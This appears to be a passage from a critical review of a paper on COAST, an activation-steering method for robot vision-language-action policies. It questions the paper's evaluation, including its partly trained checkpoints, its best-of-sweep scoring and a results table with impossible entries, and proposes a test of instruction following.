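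Miao and colleagues measured the LIBERO and MetaWorld gains on checkpoints from early in fine-tuning, because the fully trained policies rarely fail there. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the official π0.5 policy succeeded 92% of the time on LIBERO-Long, compared with 80% with COAST. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* concludes in its conference abstract that VLAs have the relevant knowledge but fail to retrieve it when they generate actions. On LIBERO, a simpler explanation is that the policies were only partly trained. The RoboCasa results for GR00T N1.5 support the conclusion better, because that policy was fully trained.

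Some of the gain may also come from choosing the best settings after testing. According to the main text, the researchers chose the settings on the 15 fitting attempts and tested them on 30 new ones. But the caption to π0.5's MetaWorld results lists each score as the best of nine settings. Even if none of the nine changed the true success rate of 57%, the best would score about 70% on average with 30 attempts per setting.

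A control experiment addresses part of this concern. It shrank the hidden state by the same amounts but along random directions, and its scores were also the best from a sweep of settings. Average success fell by 3 points for π0.5 on 26 MetaWorld tasks and by 2 points for GR00T N1.5 on RoboCasa, so the choice of directions does matter. However, on the ten MetaWorld tasks for which the paper lists individual results, random directions raised average success from 36% to 61%, and COAST raised it to 79%. More than half of COAST's gain on these tasks therefore did not require directions linked to success. Random directions must have lowered average success on the other 16 tasks.

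Miao and colleagues also report that an edit fitted on one task can help with another when the tasks share failure patterns. The table for this experiment can't be right as printed, because it lists a gain of 80 percentage points for a LIBERO task whose success rate was 60% without an edit. Several other entries would also put success above 100%.

### Better at the task, or better at following instructions?

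A higher success rate does not show that the policy follows its instruction more closely. Each COAST edit comes from attempts at one task, and the experimenter chooses the edit for the task being tested. The edit itself can therefore specify the task, much as Li's text latents did for π0. In LIBERO, where objects barely move between attempts, the edit could also raise the success rate by making the arm repeat a demonstrated path more consistently.

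Two results suggest that COAST does more than repeat a recorded path. RoboCasa changes the kitchen, the objects and their positions in every attempt, so repeating a fixed path should rarely work, yet success rose there too. The researchers also took four MetaWorld tasks at which π0-FAST had failed all 16 attempts, and suppressed only the directions typical of failure. Success rose to 38%, 12% and 6% on three of them. The edit could not have contained a recorded successful path, because there were no successful attempts to fit it to. These are again the best scores from a sweep, and the 6% is a single success.

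Neither result shows whether the edited policy still follows the instruction. The Goal suite would suit this test because its ten tasks share a scene. An experimenter could fit an edit on attempts to put the bowl on the plate, then ask the robot to put the bowl on the stove. If the robot puts the bowl on the plate, the edit encodes that task. If it puts the bowl on the stove more often than it does without the edit, COAST has improved something that the policy uses across tasks.
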